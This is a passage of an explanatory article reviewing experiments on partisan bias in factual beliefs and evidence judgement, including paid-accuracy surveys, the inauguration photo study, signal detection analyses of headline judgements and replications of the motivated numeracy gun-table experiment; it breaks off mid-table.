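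A Democrat who gave the wrong answer in 1988 might have believed it, or might have known better but not wanted to give Reagan credit. Or they might have had no idea and guessed that unemployment was up, since a Republican was president. Prior and colleagues expected people who guessed this way to think harder, and rely less on their party, if they had a reason to be accurate. Offering money for correct answers should therefore change the answers of people who were guessing or insincere, but not of people who believed the wrong answer.

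### Paying for right answers

Prior and colleagues tried this in two national surveys, each with five questions about the economy, including the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In October 2004, they offered some of the 618 participants $1 for each right answer. In spring 2008, they offered a third of the 1,511 participants $2 for each right answer and asked another third to be as accurate as they could. They also mentioned President George W. Bush in the questions for half of the participants. They set a time limit to stop people looking up the answers.

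They measured bias as the share of questions on which people made mistakes that suited their party, minus the share on which they made mistakes that didn't. Malka and Adelman report that in 2004, payment reduced the bias from 12.9% to 8.1%, although chance could have produced a fall that large nearly one time in ten. In 2008, when the questions didn't mention Bush, the bias fell from 9.9% to 3.8% with payment and to 3.4% with the message alone. When the questions did mention him, neither payment nor the message made any difference.

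In the first experiment in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) rewarded right answers with entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, they paid some participants only for right answers and others for "don't know" as well. They then repeated the second experiment with a single question, about the change in unemployment during Barack Obama's first term. They placed every answer, correct or not, on a scale from the most Democratic to the most Republican. The table shows the party gap as a percentage of the scale's length.

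| Experiment | No payment | Payment for right answers | Payment for right answers and "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.8 | 5.3 | |
| Second | 14.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Unemployment under Obama | 36.6 | 23.4 | 14.4 |

Paying people to answer "don't know" gives them a reason to admit that they are unsure. If a right answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 25 cents, a person who cares only about the money should answer only if they think they have more than a one in four chance of being right. In the second experiment, people who had this option took it almost half the time. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know. Bullock goes further in *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*, from Northwestern's IPR, saying that with the slightest encouragement to admit ignorance, "the partisan gap collapses".

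Part of that collapse comes from the scoring. Bullock and colleagues counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. If half of all answers become neutral and the rest stay the same, a gap of 5.8 falls to 2.9. The gap they found was 2.8. So the people who still gave an answer were probably about as divided as those paid only for right answers. The neutral score is fair for people who have no idea of the answer, and it is useful to know that so many people have none. But it means that much of the extra fall came from people who stopped guessing rather than from people who admitted an awkward truth.

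These experiments leave little doubt that ordinary surveys exaggerate some party gaps. In the two main experiments by Bullock and colleagues, paying people for right answers removed more than half of the gap. It is much less clear that payment would do the same in the disputes people care about most. Malka and Adelman point out that most of the questions either concerned matters on which the parties differed only mildly or missed the point of the dispute. One asked for the exact rise in average temperature since the middle of the twentieth century, which few people on either side could have given. On the unemployment question, where the initial gap was much larger, payment removed only about a third of it, and that fall could have been due to chance. In the 2008 survey, just naming the president cancelled the effect of payment.

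### Guessing what the researcher wants

Payment may also lead people to report what they think the researcher counts as correct. Someone who believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old could still write "4.5 billion" in a geology quiz to earn $2. A Republican who thought that the government had falsified its unemployment figures under Obama could likewise give the official figure without believing it. The gap between the parties' answers would then shrink even if everyone's unpaid answers had been sincere.

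The message that Prior and colleagues used in 2008 worked without any money, but it still showed readers whose figures would count as right. It began by saying that the government gathers statistics about the economy and that the researchers wanted to know whether the public had heard about them. People could therefore have given the official figure without believing it. Paying people to answer "don't know" doesn't remove this difficulty either, since a person may be sure of their own view and unsure of the official number.

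This is probably a small problem for questions about unemployment and the federal debt, since most people have no private theory about the size of the debt. It would be a serious problem for a question on which one side rejects the official source, such as whether an election was honest. Payment could also make insincerity look rarer than it is, if some people would rather support their side than earn $2. So the experiments don't show what share of partisan answers are insincere, and that share may well vary by question.

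### A question with a visible answer

The political scientist Brian Schaffner and the pollster Samantha Luks tested sincerity without paying anyone. In January 2017, the White House press secretary insisted that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Obama's in 2009. According to IFLScience's *Trump Supporters And The Emperor's New Crowd Size*, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 Americans two or three days after the ceremony and showed them a photograph of each crowd, labelled only A and B. They asked half the participants which picture came from which inauguration, and the other half which picture had more people in it.

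People can answer the second question just by looking, since one picture is full of people and the other has large empty spaces. In Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks report that about one in seven Trump voters nevertheless chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of nonvoters. A few of the wrong answers were no doubt slips, but slips can't explain the difference. The researchers infer that these Trump voters knew the right answer and gave the wrong one to support their side. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) describes a later study by other researchers that repeated the test and again found more wrong answers among Republicans than among Democrats.

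Among Trump voters who had a reason to lie, the share who did may be higher than one in seven. Those who didn't recognise the pictures had no such reason and would have picked the fuller one. In the half of the sample that matched pictures to inaugurations, 41% of Trump voters got it wrong. If only 59% of Trump voters knew which crowd was his, as many as a quarter of those who knew may have given a false answer about its size. But some of the 41% may have recognised the pictures and matched them wrongly to support their side.

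Either way, the great majority of Trump voters gave the answer they could see was right. The only claim tested flattered a Republican, so Clinton voters had no reason to lie about it, and their 2% doesn't show that Democrats are more honest. To compare the parties, researchers would also need to test an equally obvious fact that embarrasses a Democrat. Fear of losing friends can't fully explain why anyone lied, because their friends couldn't see their answers. Some people may enjoy defying a question they think is meant to embarrass them, or hope to influence the published result.

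People may sincerely believe their side's claims when no photograph can settle them. Graham and Yair (2023), who studied belief in fraud at the 2020 election, note that researchers have found strong signs of expressive responding (giving answers one doesn't believe to show support for one's side) on some questions and none on others. R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Erik Nisbet surveyed the same people eight times during and after that election, and *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, reports that people generally did believe the falsehoods they said they believed.

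### What people do with facts they admit

Prior and colleagues called their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". They hoped that a Democrat who won't tell a pollster that unemployment fell under a Republican still knows it and can take it into account when voting. Journalists similarly used this research to play down alarming polls, including a 2017 survey that Malka co-wrote, which suggested that many Republicans would accept a plainly authoritarian step if Trump supported it.

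Malka and Adelman doubt that the hidden knowledge makes much difference, because a person who misreports a fact out of loyalty is still loyal when voting. They think supporters often use factual beliefs as interchangeable reasons for backing a party they would back anyway, and replace any reason that becomes too hard to defend. This would also explain why the viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment learned awkward facts from CNN without measurably changing how they planned to vote.

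Research on the Iraq war supports the same conclusion. Brian Gaines and colleagues reported in 2007 that Democrats and Republicans had come to give similar figures for American casualties and to agree that troops had not found weapons of mass destruction. But they disagreed about whether the casualties were high or low, and about why nobody had found the weapons. A survey that paid them for accurate answers about the casualties would have found hardly any difference between the parties.

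## How partisans judge studies, arguments and news

Many partisans sincerely believe the false claims they repeat to pollsters, perhaps partly because of how they handle evidence. Evidence is congenial if it favours what a person's side says or wants, and uncongenial if it goes against that. Wanting a particular answer can affect how a person treats evidence at three points.

A supporter of gun control who wants to know whether background checks reduce murders has to decide what to read, how closely to check it, and how good the evidence must be. She may start with the website of a group she agrees with. She may accept a favourable study after reading the summary, but read an unfavourable one to the end, looking for mistakes. She may also demand stronger evidence from the unfavourable study. She can do all this without ignoring or misreporting any evidence.

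The experiments with Fox viewers and Facebook feeds dealt with what people come across. In most experiments on how people check evidence and what standards they apply, the researchers choose the evidence so that everyone judges the same thing.

Checking evidence closely is not a fault in itself. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) cites research outside politics in which people were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones when they disliked the conclusion. The gun control supporter may therefore be right about the flaws in the unfavourable study, and her mistake is to miss similar flaws in the favourable one.

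### Two studies of the death penalty

In the best-known experiment on this subject, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study found fewer murders with the death penalty, and the other found more. The studies also differed in method: one compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, while the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The researchers swapped the results for half of the participants, so each method appeared with both results.

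Supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was better research, though they would have rated the studies alike if they had judged only the methods. Psychologists use the term biased assimilation for this tendency to judge the same evidence as stronger when it supports one's own view. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports the size of the effect as a correlation of 0.64 between whether a study agreed with people's views and how they rated it. A correlation of 0 would mean that agreement made no difference to the ratings, and 1 that it determined them completely.

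Lord and colleagues also reported that the two sides moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. This finding became famous, but later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce it. The original study had only asked participants how they thought their opinions had changed, and people are poor judges of that. The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that evidence tended to move people on both sides toward the position it supported.

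A person can mark down a study and still learn from it. In the earlier gun law example, the opponent marked each favourable study down from 3 to 2 but still moved towards its conclusion.

In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested all three points with arguments instead of studies. In two experiments, about 260 students gave their views on gun control and affirmative action. On one issue, they chose which arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each one. On the other, they rated four arguments for and four against. They rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, spent longer on those they disagreed with and wrote more objections to them. Students who knew a lot about politics were especially likely to choose arguments from their own side.

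Ditto and colleagues left this work out of their analysis because the arguments for and against differed in content, so one set may have been better. A difference in quality can't explain why supporters and opponents of gun control disagreed about the same arguments, but their earlier beliefs might explain it. Taber and Lodge also reported that some students' views became more extreme, mainly among those who were more knowledgeable or had strong opinions. Guess and Coppock found no such effect in their much larger samples, although their participants did not choose what to read.

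### Truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Researchers can test people's judgment of news headlines by choosing ones they know to be true or false, and then see what sort of mistakes people make. They can't do this with ratings of a study's quality, because there is no correct rating to compare them with. A person may believe a false headline because they can't tell true from false, or because they are too ready to say "true". Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates these two causes.

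Truth sensitivity is how well a person tells true statements from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how plausible a statement must seem before the person accepts it. Researchers calculate both from H, the share of true statements that the person accepts, and F, the share of false statements that the person accepts:

truth sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

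Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 congenial and 100 uncongenial statements, and half of each set is true.

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
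| Anna, congenial | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Anna, uncongenial | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Ben, congenial | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ben, uncongenial | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.51 | 0 |

Anna gets 70 answers right in each set, so a test that counted only right answers would not detect her bias. But most of her mistakes on congenial statements come from believing false ones, and most on uncongenial statements come from rejecting true ones. Her threshold is 0.59 lower for congenial statements. Ben has no such bias but gets only 60 answers right in each set, so Anna is both more partisan than Ben and better at telling true from false.

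Real people seem to combine Anna's bias with Ben's weaker ability to tell true from false. In the political part of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants accepted 46% of true statements and 28% of false ones. Their truth sensitivity averaged 0.52, and their bias towards their own side averaged 0.66. They were hardly gullible, since they rejected more than half of the true statements.

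Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, used this method in four experiments with 2,423 Democrats and Republicans. Participants saw 60 headlines that had appeared online, without outlet names. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and each set was split evenly between headlines favouring Democrats and headlines favouring Republicans. In the first experiment, some participants said whether each headline was true, and others said whether they would share it.

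People who judged whether headlines were true could tell true ones from false ones fairly well, whether the headlines were congenial or not. But they had a much lower threshold for judging congenial headlines true. People deciding what to share favored congenial headlines about as strongly, and whether a headline was true had no detectable effect on their choices. This fits the earlier finding that people pass on some stories to stay on good terms with their group.

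Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports that political agreement with a politician's statement affected people's general readiness to believe it (an effect of about 0.66) much more than their ability to tell true statements from false ones (about 0.08).

Haste seems to explain some mistakes in judging headlines, but not why those mistakes favour one's own party. In the second experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, some participants had seven seconds to give their first reaction to each headline, while others could think for as long as they liked. Those with more time were slightly better at telling true from false, but just as biased. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports a similar result.

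Gawronski and colleagues also tested whether bias or low truth sensitivity better predicts who believes false headlines. They measured both on half of the headlines and used them to predict each person's answers to the other half, so that the same answers didn't count twice. Bias was by far the better predictor. It made people more likely to believe false headlines that suited their party and less likely to believe false ones that didn't.

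People may have a lower threshold for congenial headlines because of what they already believe, rather than because they want them to be true. A Democrat who has read many accurate stories about Republican misconduct may find another one plausible. The third experiment tested for a motive by making some participants feel better about themselves and others worse. If people favour their side's claims to protect their identity, those who feel threatened should be more biased, but the researchers found no measurable difference. People who felt more confident were somewhat more biased when judging truth, which Gawronski and colleagues thought was better explained by existing beliefs than by motive.

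### Giving people a side at random

Democrats and Republicans have spent years reading different things, so an experiment that compares them can't easily separate what they want from what they know. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided this problem by giving people a new identity in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults.

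The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants took a sham personality test that appeared to decide which team they belonged to. Everyone then judged whether a series of statements was true. Some favored Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favored Greece.

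Because people were assigned to teams at random, members of Team Spain had no reason to know more about Spain than members of Team Greece did, and the researchers found no difference in prior knowledge. People still had a lower threshold for accepting statements that flattered their own team. The result resembled a small party gap, even though the two teams had, on average, the same information, habits of trust and earlier beliefs.

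This is strong evidence against the view that differences in information explain all partisan bias. Unlike the students in Babcock's lawsuit experiment, members of Team Spain had no case to argue, and they didn't risk losing friends. Belonging to a group therefore seems to be enough to shift the threshold a little, though advocacy and social pressure may shift it more.

Experiments with invented teams can't measure how much of the gap between real parties comes from motive. A Republican may have voted for the party for 30 years and married another Republican, while a member of Team Spain joined a few minutes ago, which suggests that the motive is stronger in real politics. But few Americans know how many Nobel Prizes Greece has won, and when people are guessing, even a faint preference can change their answer. It may have much less effect on someone who knows the subject well. Real partisans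 also differ in what they have read and whom they trust, and an experiment that removes those differences can't measure how much they matter.

The team may also have changed people's answers without making them want any statement to be true. Someone who has just heard that they resemble the Spanish may think of good things about Spain more easily, which could make a flattering statement sound more plausible. Others may have answered "true" to play along with their team, as some Trump voters apparently did with the inauguration photographs. These explanations do not depend on prior knowledge either, so random assignment doesn't rule them out.

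### Judging a study before seeing its result

In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto looked for a motive behind real partisans' judgments of research. In four studies with 4,010 people, some participants rated the quality of politically relevant research before learning its result, and others rated the same research afterward.

People can't favour a result they haven't seen, so the blind ratings give an impartial standard. Suppose people who don't know a study's result rate it 6 out of 10, while partisans who know the result rate it 7 if they like the result and 3 if they don't. Liking the result adds 1 point and disliking it takes away 3, so most of the bias in this example comes from excessive criticism. Without the blind ratings, a researcher would see only a 4-point gap and couldn't tell which rating was distorted.

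Celniker and Ditto also measured what people wanted to be true and what they already believed, and each affected the ratings independently of the other. This fits the result with invented teams, and it has the advantage of involving political questions that people already cared about. But the researchers could not randomly assign what people wanted. People who want a gun law to work usually also believe that it works, and no short questionnaire measures a belief perfectly. Some of the apparent effect of desire may therefore have been an effect of belief.

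Even when people have a motive for rejecting evidence, it may be their political values rather than loyalty to a party. Someone may reject a study because it embarrasses the Democrats, or because it threatens a cause they would care about whichever party supported it. These motives are hard to separate in the United States, where party and political values are closely aligned. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tried to separate them in Germany, which has several large parties. They asked 1,359 Germans to judge 20 statements about climate and energy or about migration and crime. They compared how accurate people were when the correct answer suited the left and when it suited the right.

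Political values alone explained about 44% of the variation in people's bias, and party alone explained about 28%. Adding party to values raised the share explained by only 2 percentage points, which suggests that much of what looks like party loyalty is attachment to causes. However, values were measured by asking people whether they worried about climate change and about more foreigners coming to the country. Responses depend partly on what people think is happening, so the answers reflect factual beliefs as well as values.

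### Party against truth in the headlines

*When Politics Trumps Truth*, a Stanford study by Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues, compared the influence of party with that of truth. The researchers showed Americans headlines about Donald Trump in 2020, some real and the rest made up by the researchers. Half were favourable to Trump and half unfavourable. According to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, the researchers told participants that the study was about memory and communication, so they wouldn't be on their guard. The invented headlines included one in which Trump beat a chess grandmaster and another in which he attended an orgy dressed as the pope.

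Participants rated how likely each story was to be true, from 1 to 5. In the main sample, they rated real headlines 0.51 points higher than fake ones, and headlines that suited them 1.17 points higher than those that didn't. On average, they rated fake stories that suited them 0.65 points higher than real stories that didn't. People with a bachelor's degree did this about as much as people without one.

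An earlier review had concluded the opposite, that truth matters over four times as much as political agreement. Geoffrey Cohen, who ran the welfare experiments and is the senior author of the Stanford study, attributes the difference to method. For example, earlier researchers had often shown participants the name of the news source, which lets people reject a false story because they don't recognise the website.

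Both ratios depend on the headlines used, so neither is a fixed fact about human judgement. Schwalbe and colleagues deliberately included some real headlines that were hard to believe and some fake ones that were not outrageous. If they had used only absurd fakes and well-known truths, truth would have mattered more. They also chose headlines about Trump, about whom few Americans were neutral in 2020. Party would probably have mattered less if the headlines had been about a little-known senator.

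Political agreement changed the ratings of real headlines by about 1.27 points and those of fake headlines by 1.07. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that people's resistance to unwelcome truths is a bigger problem than their belief in welcome falsehoods. But differences in what people had already heard could also explain the gap. Each side's media leave out stories that don't help their side, so a Trump supporter may have heard a real story that favoured him when an opponent had not. Nobody could have heard the invented stories before, so the 1.07 points must come from people's general opinion of Trump, their wishes, or both.

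### Whether one side is more biased

Each party's supporters think the other side is the biased one. Ditto and colleagues found this when they surveyed 951 visitors to a moral psychology website. To see who was right, they combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants in total. They included only experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged almost identical information that differed in whether it suited them, as in the study of the death penalty. Participants also had to judge the information itself, not just give an opinion on the wider issue.

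The average correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245. If half of a group saw a version that suited their politics and the other half saw one that conflicted with theirs, the typical person in the first half would rate their version more favourably than roughly 69% of the second half rated theirs. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased on average, but results varied widely between experiments.

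| Experiment | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's welfare programmes | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Studies of the death penalty (1979) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| A health care policy | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| An abortion policy | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| Average of all 51 | 0.235 | 0.255 |

A negative figure means that people preferred the uncongenial version. The two most famous experiments, on welfare and the death penalty, found the largest overall effects of the 51, but had only 79 and 48 participants. Anyone who knew only those two would think partisans are far more biased than they usually are. The average effect was 0.27 in published experiments and 0.14 in unpublished ones, although the two sides were about equally biased in both sets of experiments.

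The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost reject this conclusion in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argue that researchers had picked topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the sides. They add that judging new information by what one already believes can be rational, and that speaking of bias makes no sense without a standard of accuracy. In their view, other research shows that careful habits of thought are more common among American liberals.

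The complaint about topics has some force, because an average depends on what goes into it. Experiments on health care alone might have made conservatives look more biased, and experiments on abortion alone might have done the same for liberals. Ditto replies that most of the researchers weren't trying to compare the two sides, and that nobody could list every political issue and draw a fair sample. He adds that a fair comparison needs topics on which both sides care about the answer. Even when both sides have an equal reason to be biased, they may not be equally biased. The German results also suggest that the topic matters, since the same participants leaned slightly left on climate and right on migration and crime.

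Ditto's reply is only partly convincing on whether these judgements are biased at all. He reports that more than 90% of 401 people called results like these biased, but that only shows how people use the word. He also gives examples that earlier beliefs can hardly explain. One is that people accept an unclear mark on a ballot when the vote is for their own candidate and reject the same mark when it isn't. The evidence for this is weak, because the combined analysis gives that experiment an effect of only 0.04 among 100 people, which could easily be chance. A better example is an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a protest. They were more likely to see the protesters as intimidating if they opposed the cause, and the effect was 0.37.

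Baron and Jost's point about accuracy is separate from the question of bias, because one party's supporters may hold more false beliefs than the other's without being more biased in how they judge evidence. Suppose both sides accept 40% of the congenial false stories they see, but one side's media publish twice as many. That side's supporters will believe twice as many false stories. Ditto accepts that such a difference is possible, and says comparing the two sides' accuracy would not show what caused it.

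The Stanford study, which used equal numbers of stories for and against Trump, found that his supporters and opponents were equally inclined to believe false stories that suited their side over true ones that didn't. The bias in sharing was somewhat larger among his supporters, at 0.52 standard deviations compared with 0.38 among his opponents. Together, the experiments give little reason to think that either side judges evidence much more fairly in general, though the sides may still differ on particular topics. Celniker and Ditto suggest comparing the parties by measuring each side's judgements of a study against blind ratings, which people give before they know whom the study helps.

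## Reading data tables, and whether ability with numbers helps

A reading of a table of results is either right or wrong, unlike a rating of a study's quality. Researchers can therefore use tables to test whether people misread numbers that go against their side, and whether skill with numbers protects them. Most of this work uses a puzzle from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017).

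### A table that misleads

Participants read that researchers have compared cities that recently banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public with cities that have no such ban. The table gives the number of cities in each group where crime rose and the number where it fell over the next year. Participants see only these counts, not the percentages in the last column here.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
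|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

They then have to say whether crime was more likely to decrease or more likely to increase in cities with a ban than in cities without one. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the others, so a decrease was more likely in the cities with a ban.

Two shortcuts lead readers to conclude wrongly that the ban failed. One is to compare 223 with 75 along the top row, which ignores the cities without a ban, where crime rose in an even larger share of them. The other is to compare 223 with 107 down the first column. The table has more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one, so the top number would be larger even if the ban had done nothing.

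Swapping the two column labels reverses the right answer. In the swapped table, crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 of the cities without one and rose in 21. Crime therefore rose in 25% of the cities with a ban and only 16% of those without, so the cities with a ban did worse, although both shortcuts now suggest that the ban worked. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but the right answer suits supporters of gun control in one and opponents in the other.

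A real comparison like this would be weak evidence about gun laws, since cities that pass bans may differ from other cities. But participants only have to say what the numbers show, so their opinions of gun laws shouldn't affect their answers.

### The 2017 experiment

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four tables. Two were the gun ban tables, and the other two used the same numbers to show whether a new skin cream made rashes better or worse. The researchers used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Overall, 59% of participants misread their table, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

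Politics made no real difference to how people read the skin cream tables, but numeracy helped a lot. Among the most numerate tenth, who had solved at least seven of the nine problems, 75% got the right answer, compared with 48% of the more numerate half as a whole.

Only 57% of the most numerate tenth read the gun ban tables correctly. Numeracy still helped people when the right answer suited their side, but helped little when the answer didn't. The next table shows how many percentage points more likely people who solved seven problems were to read their data correctly than people who solved three, according to the researchers' statistical model.

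| What the table showed | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban did better | 32 | 3 |
| Cities with a ban did worse | 11 | 21 |

The more numerate participants were more divided. People who solved three problems were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it favoured their side than if it went against it. Among people who solved seven, the difference was 45 points. But the 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4.

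### How skill could serve identity

Kahan and colleagues designed the experiment to test two theories. The first, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree about facts because many of them can't follow the evidence. If so, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans should disagree least about what a table shows. According to the rival theory, identity-protective cognition, numerate people have the same reason as anyone else to defend their group's position and are better equipped to do it.

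Suppose a conservative who is good with numbers sees the original gun table. At a glance the ban seems to have raised crime, which is what she expected, so she stops there and gets the answer wrong. If she sees the table with the labels swapped, the ban seems at first to have worked. She doesn't like that, so she works out the percentages and finds that the cities with a ban did worse. A less numerate conservative may dislike the first impression just as much but be unable to find what is wrong with it. Skill with numbers therefore helps mainly when people dislike their first impression and would prefer the right answer.

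The results also suggest that participants looked at the numbers. If everyone had simply picked their party's answer, less numerate people would have done as well as more numerate people whenever that answer was correct, but they did much worse.

If this theory is right, better teaching of mathematics and science would not settle arguments over guns or the climate, and could make them worse. Kahan and colleagues still consider such teaching immensely important, but they think the remedy for political conflict over facts is to stop those facts from becoming signs of group loyalty.

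### Repeating the experiment

A small conference paper, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), started the first dispute over whether the result would hold up. Its participants were biased in reading political tables, but the more numerate were no more biased than the rest. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the more numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct reading that contradicted their beliefs.

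In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that the study was too small, and its participants too alike in politics and numeracy, to test his finding. Steven Sloman replied that each participant had done more tasks than Kahan's had, and that the results were too systematic to be random noise. Kahan was right about the sample. It consisted of 66 students, 1% of them conservative, as Mark Brandt points out in a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project. Giving each student more tasks can't show how conservatives reason when only about one of the students was conservative.

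*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) says that Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters also repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and reported the same result. Kahan and Peters argued that other researchers might have missed the effect because they used small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tried to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They recruited 2,355 Americans, more than twice as many as in the original experiment, from a panel that represents the whole population. One of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. The 2023 team also published its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

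Each participant gave their position on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They then took a nine-question numeracy test and read a table about cities that had or hadn't adopted a policy on that topic. The tables used the original numbers, and the correct answer was assigned at random.

People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side. More numerate people also did better, by about the same amount whether the answer suited their side (0.111 on the scale Stagnaro and colleagues used) or didn't (0.110). If the 2017 result were general, numeracy should have helped much less when the answer was unwelcome. That pattern didn't appear among liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans separately, either.

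On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the results leaned the other way. The less numerate half of participants were about 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with about 2 points for the more numerate half. Only about 470 people saw the gun table, and the difference could have been chance, so this doesn't show that numeracy reduces bias. But it is hard to reconcile with numeracy strongly increasing it. Taxation was the only topic that leaned the same way as the 2017 result, and that could also have been chance.

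The 9.3-point difference is much smaller than the 25 and 45 points in the original experiment, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Kahan and colleagues estimated theirs for people some way to the left and right of the average and used only one topic. American politics had also changed between 2013 and 2022, though the growing dislike between the parties should have made an effect of party identity easier to find.

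### The wider record

Other large experiments have also mostly failed to find that numerate people are more divided. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) report that Emil Persson and colleagues found no such general effect among 3,000 people. They also cite research in which more numerate participants were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas and company results. If the effect exists, it may depend on the topic.

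Connor and colleagues gave 746 people, recruited as British or Dutch, either the skin cream table or one about whether stricter border rules reduced radicalisation among immigrants. People's readings of the border table followed their social and economic values, but more numerate people were no more divided than less numerate people. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but couldn't afford to, so they may have missed a modest effect. Every participant had spent ten minutes researching their topic before seeing the table, which might have changed how they read it.

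*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) did not find even the basic party difference. In October 2020 the researchers gave 1,500 Americans tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, which Trump had promoted. Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well whichever side the right answer favoured, although the parties disagreed bitterly about the pandemic.

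Published counts of successful and failed attempts to reproduce the 2017 result differ. In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four main attempts, all successful, including Kahan and Peters's own. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues listed one independent success, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Several of the failures came later, which explains part of the difference. The name "motivated numeracy" also causes confusion because it can refer to either of two findings, that people's values influence how they read the table or that numeracy widens the division. Connor and colleagues found only the first, but say they reproduced the effect. A replication reported as successful may therefore have reproduced only one of the two findings.

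Even where numerate people are more divided, they may be relying more on their prior beliefs rather than protecting their identity. Yu and Opfer found some support for this among 1,000 American adults. Numeracy didn't widen the political division, but it helped people more when the table agreed with what they already thought, even about the skin cream. However, they hadn't planned this analysis, and their more numerate participants did worse than others whenever the right answer was a decrease in crime or rashes, which neither explanation predicts. When Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account, numeracy helped equally whether or not the table agreed with those beliefs, and people were still about 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their side.

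### Making the numbers easier to read

The original table is easy to misread because the quickest reading is wrong. Kunda argued that people reach the answer they want only when they can make a reasonable case for it. If so, clearer numbers should reduce the bias.

Yu and Opfer replaced the table with two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities. They coloured part of each line red for cities where crime rose and the rest green for cities where it fell, so readers could compare the coloured lengths without dividing. This raised the share of right answers from 43% to 56%. Yu and Opfer describe this in their summary as 75% greater accuracy, but that figure is the increase in the odds of a right answer. The lines helped about equally whether or not the answer suited people's politics, so they made people more accurate without making them less biased.

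Simpler arithmetic doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that used rounder numbers and larger differences. Participants got more answers right but still did better when the correct answer suited their views. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that participants still had to realise they should compare proportions, and then calculate them.

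They tested two ways of doing that work for the reader, in experiments with 974 and 1,004 people in the United Kingdom. The political table was about whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They compared people with high and low scores for right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of support for strict authority and traditional morals. Each participant interpreted the same table twice, with help the second time.

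In one experiment, people were helped by a paragraph that explained the calculation and gave the resulting percentages. It made them more accurate but reduced the bias only slightly. In the other, the researchers put the percentages in the table, next to the counts, with the following results.

| | Right answer suited them | Right answer didn't suit them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
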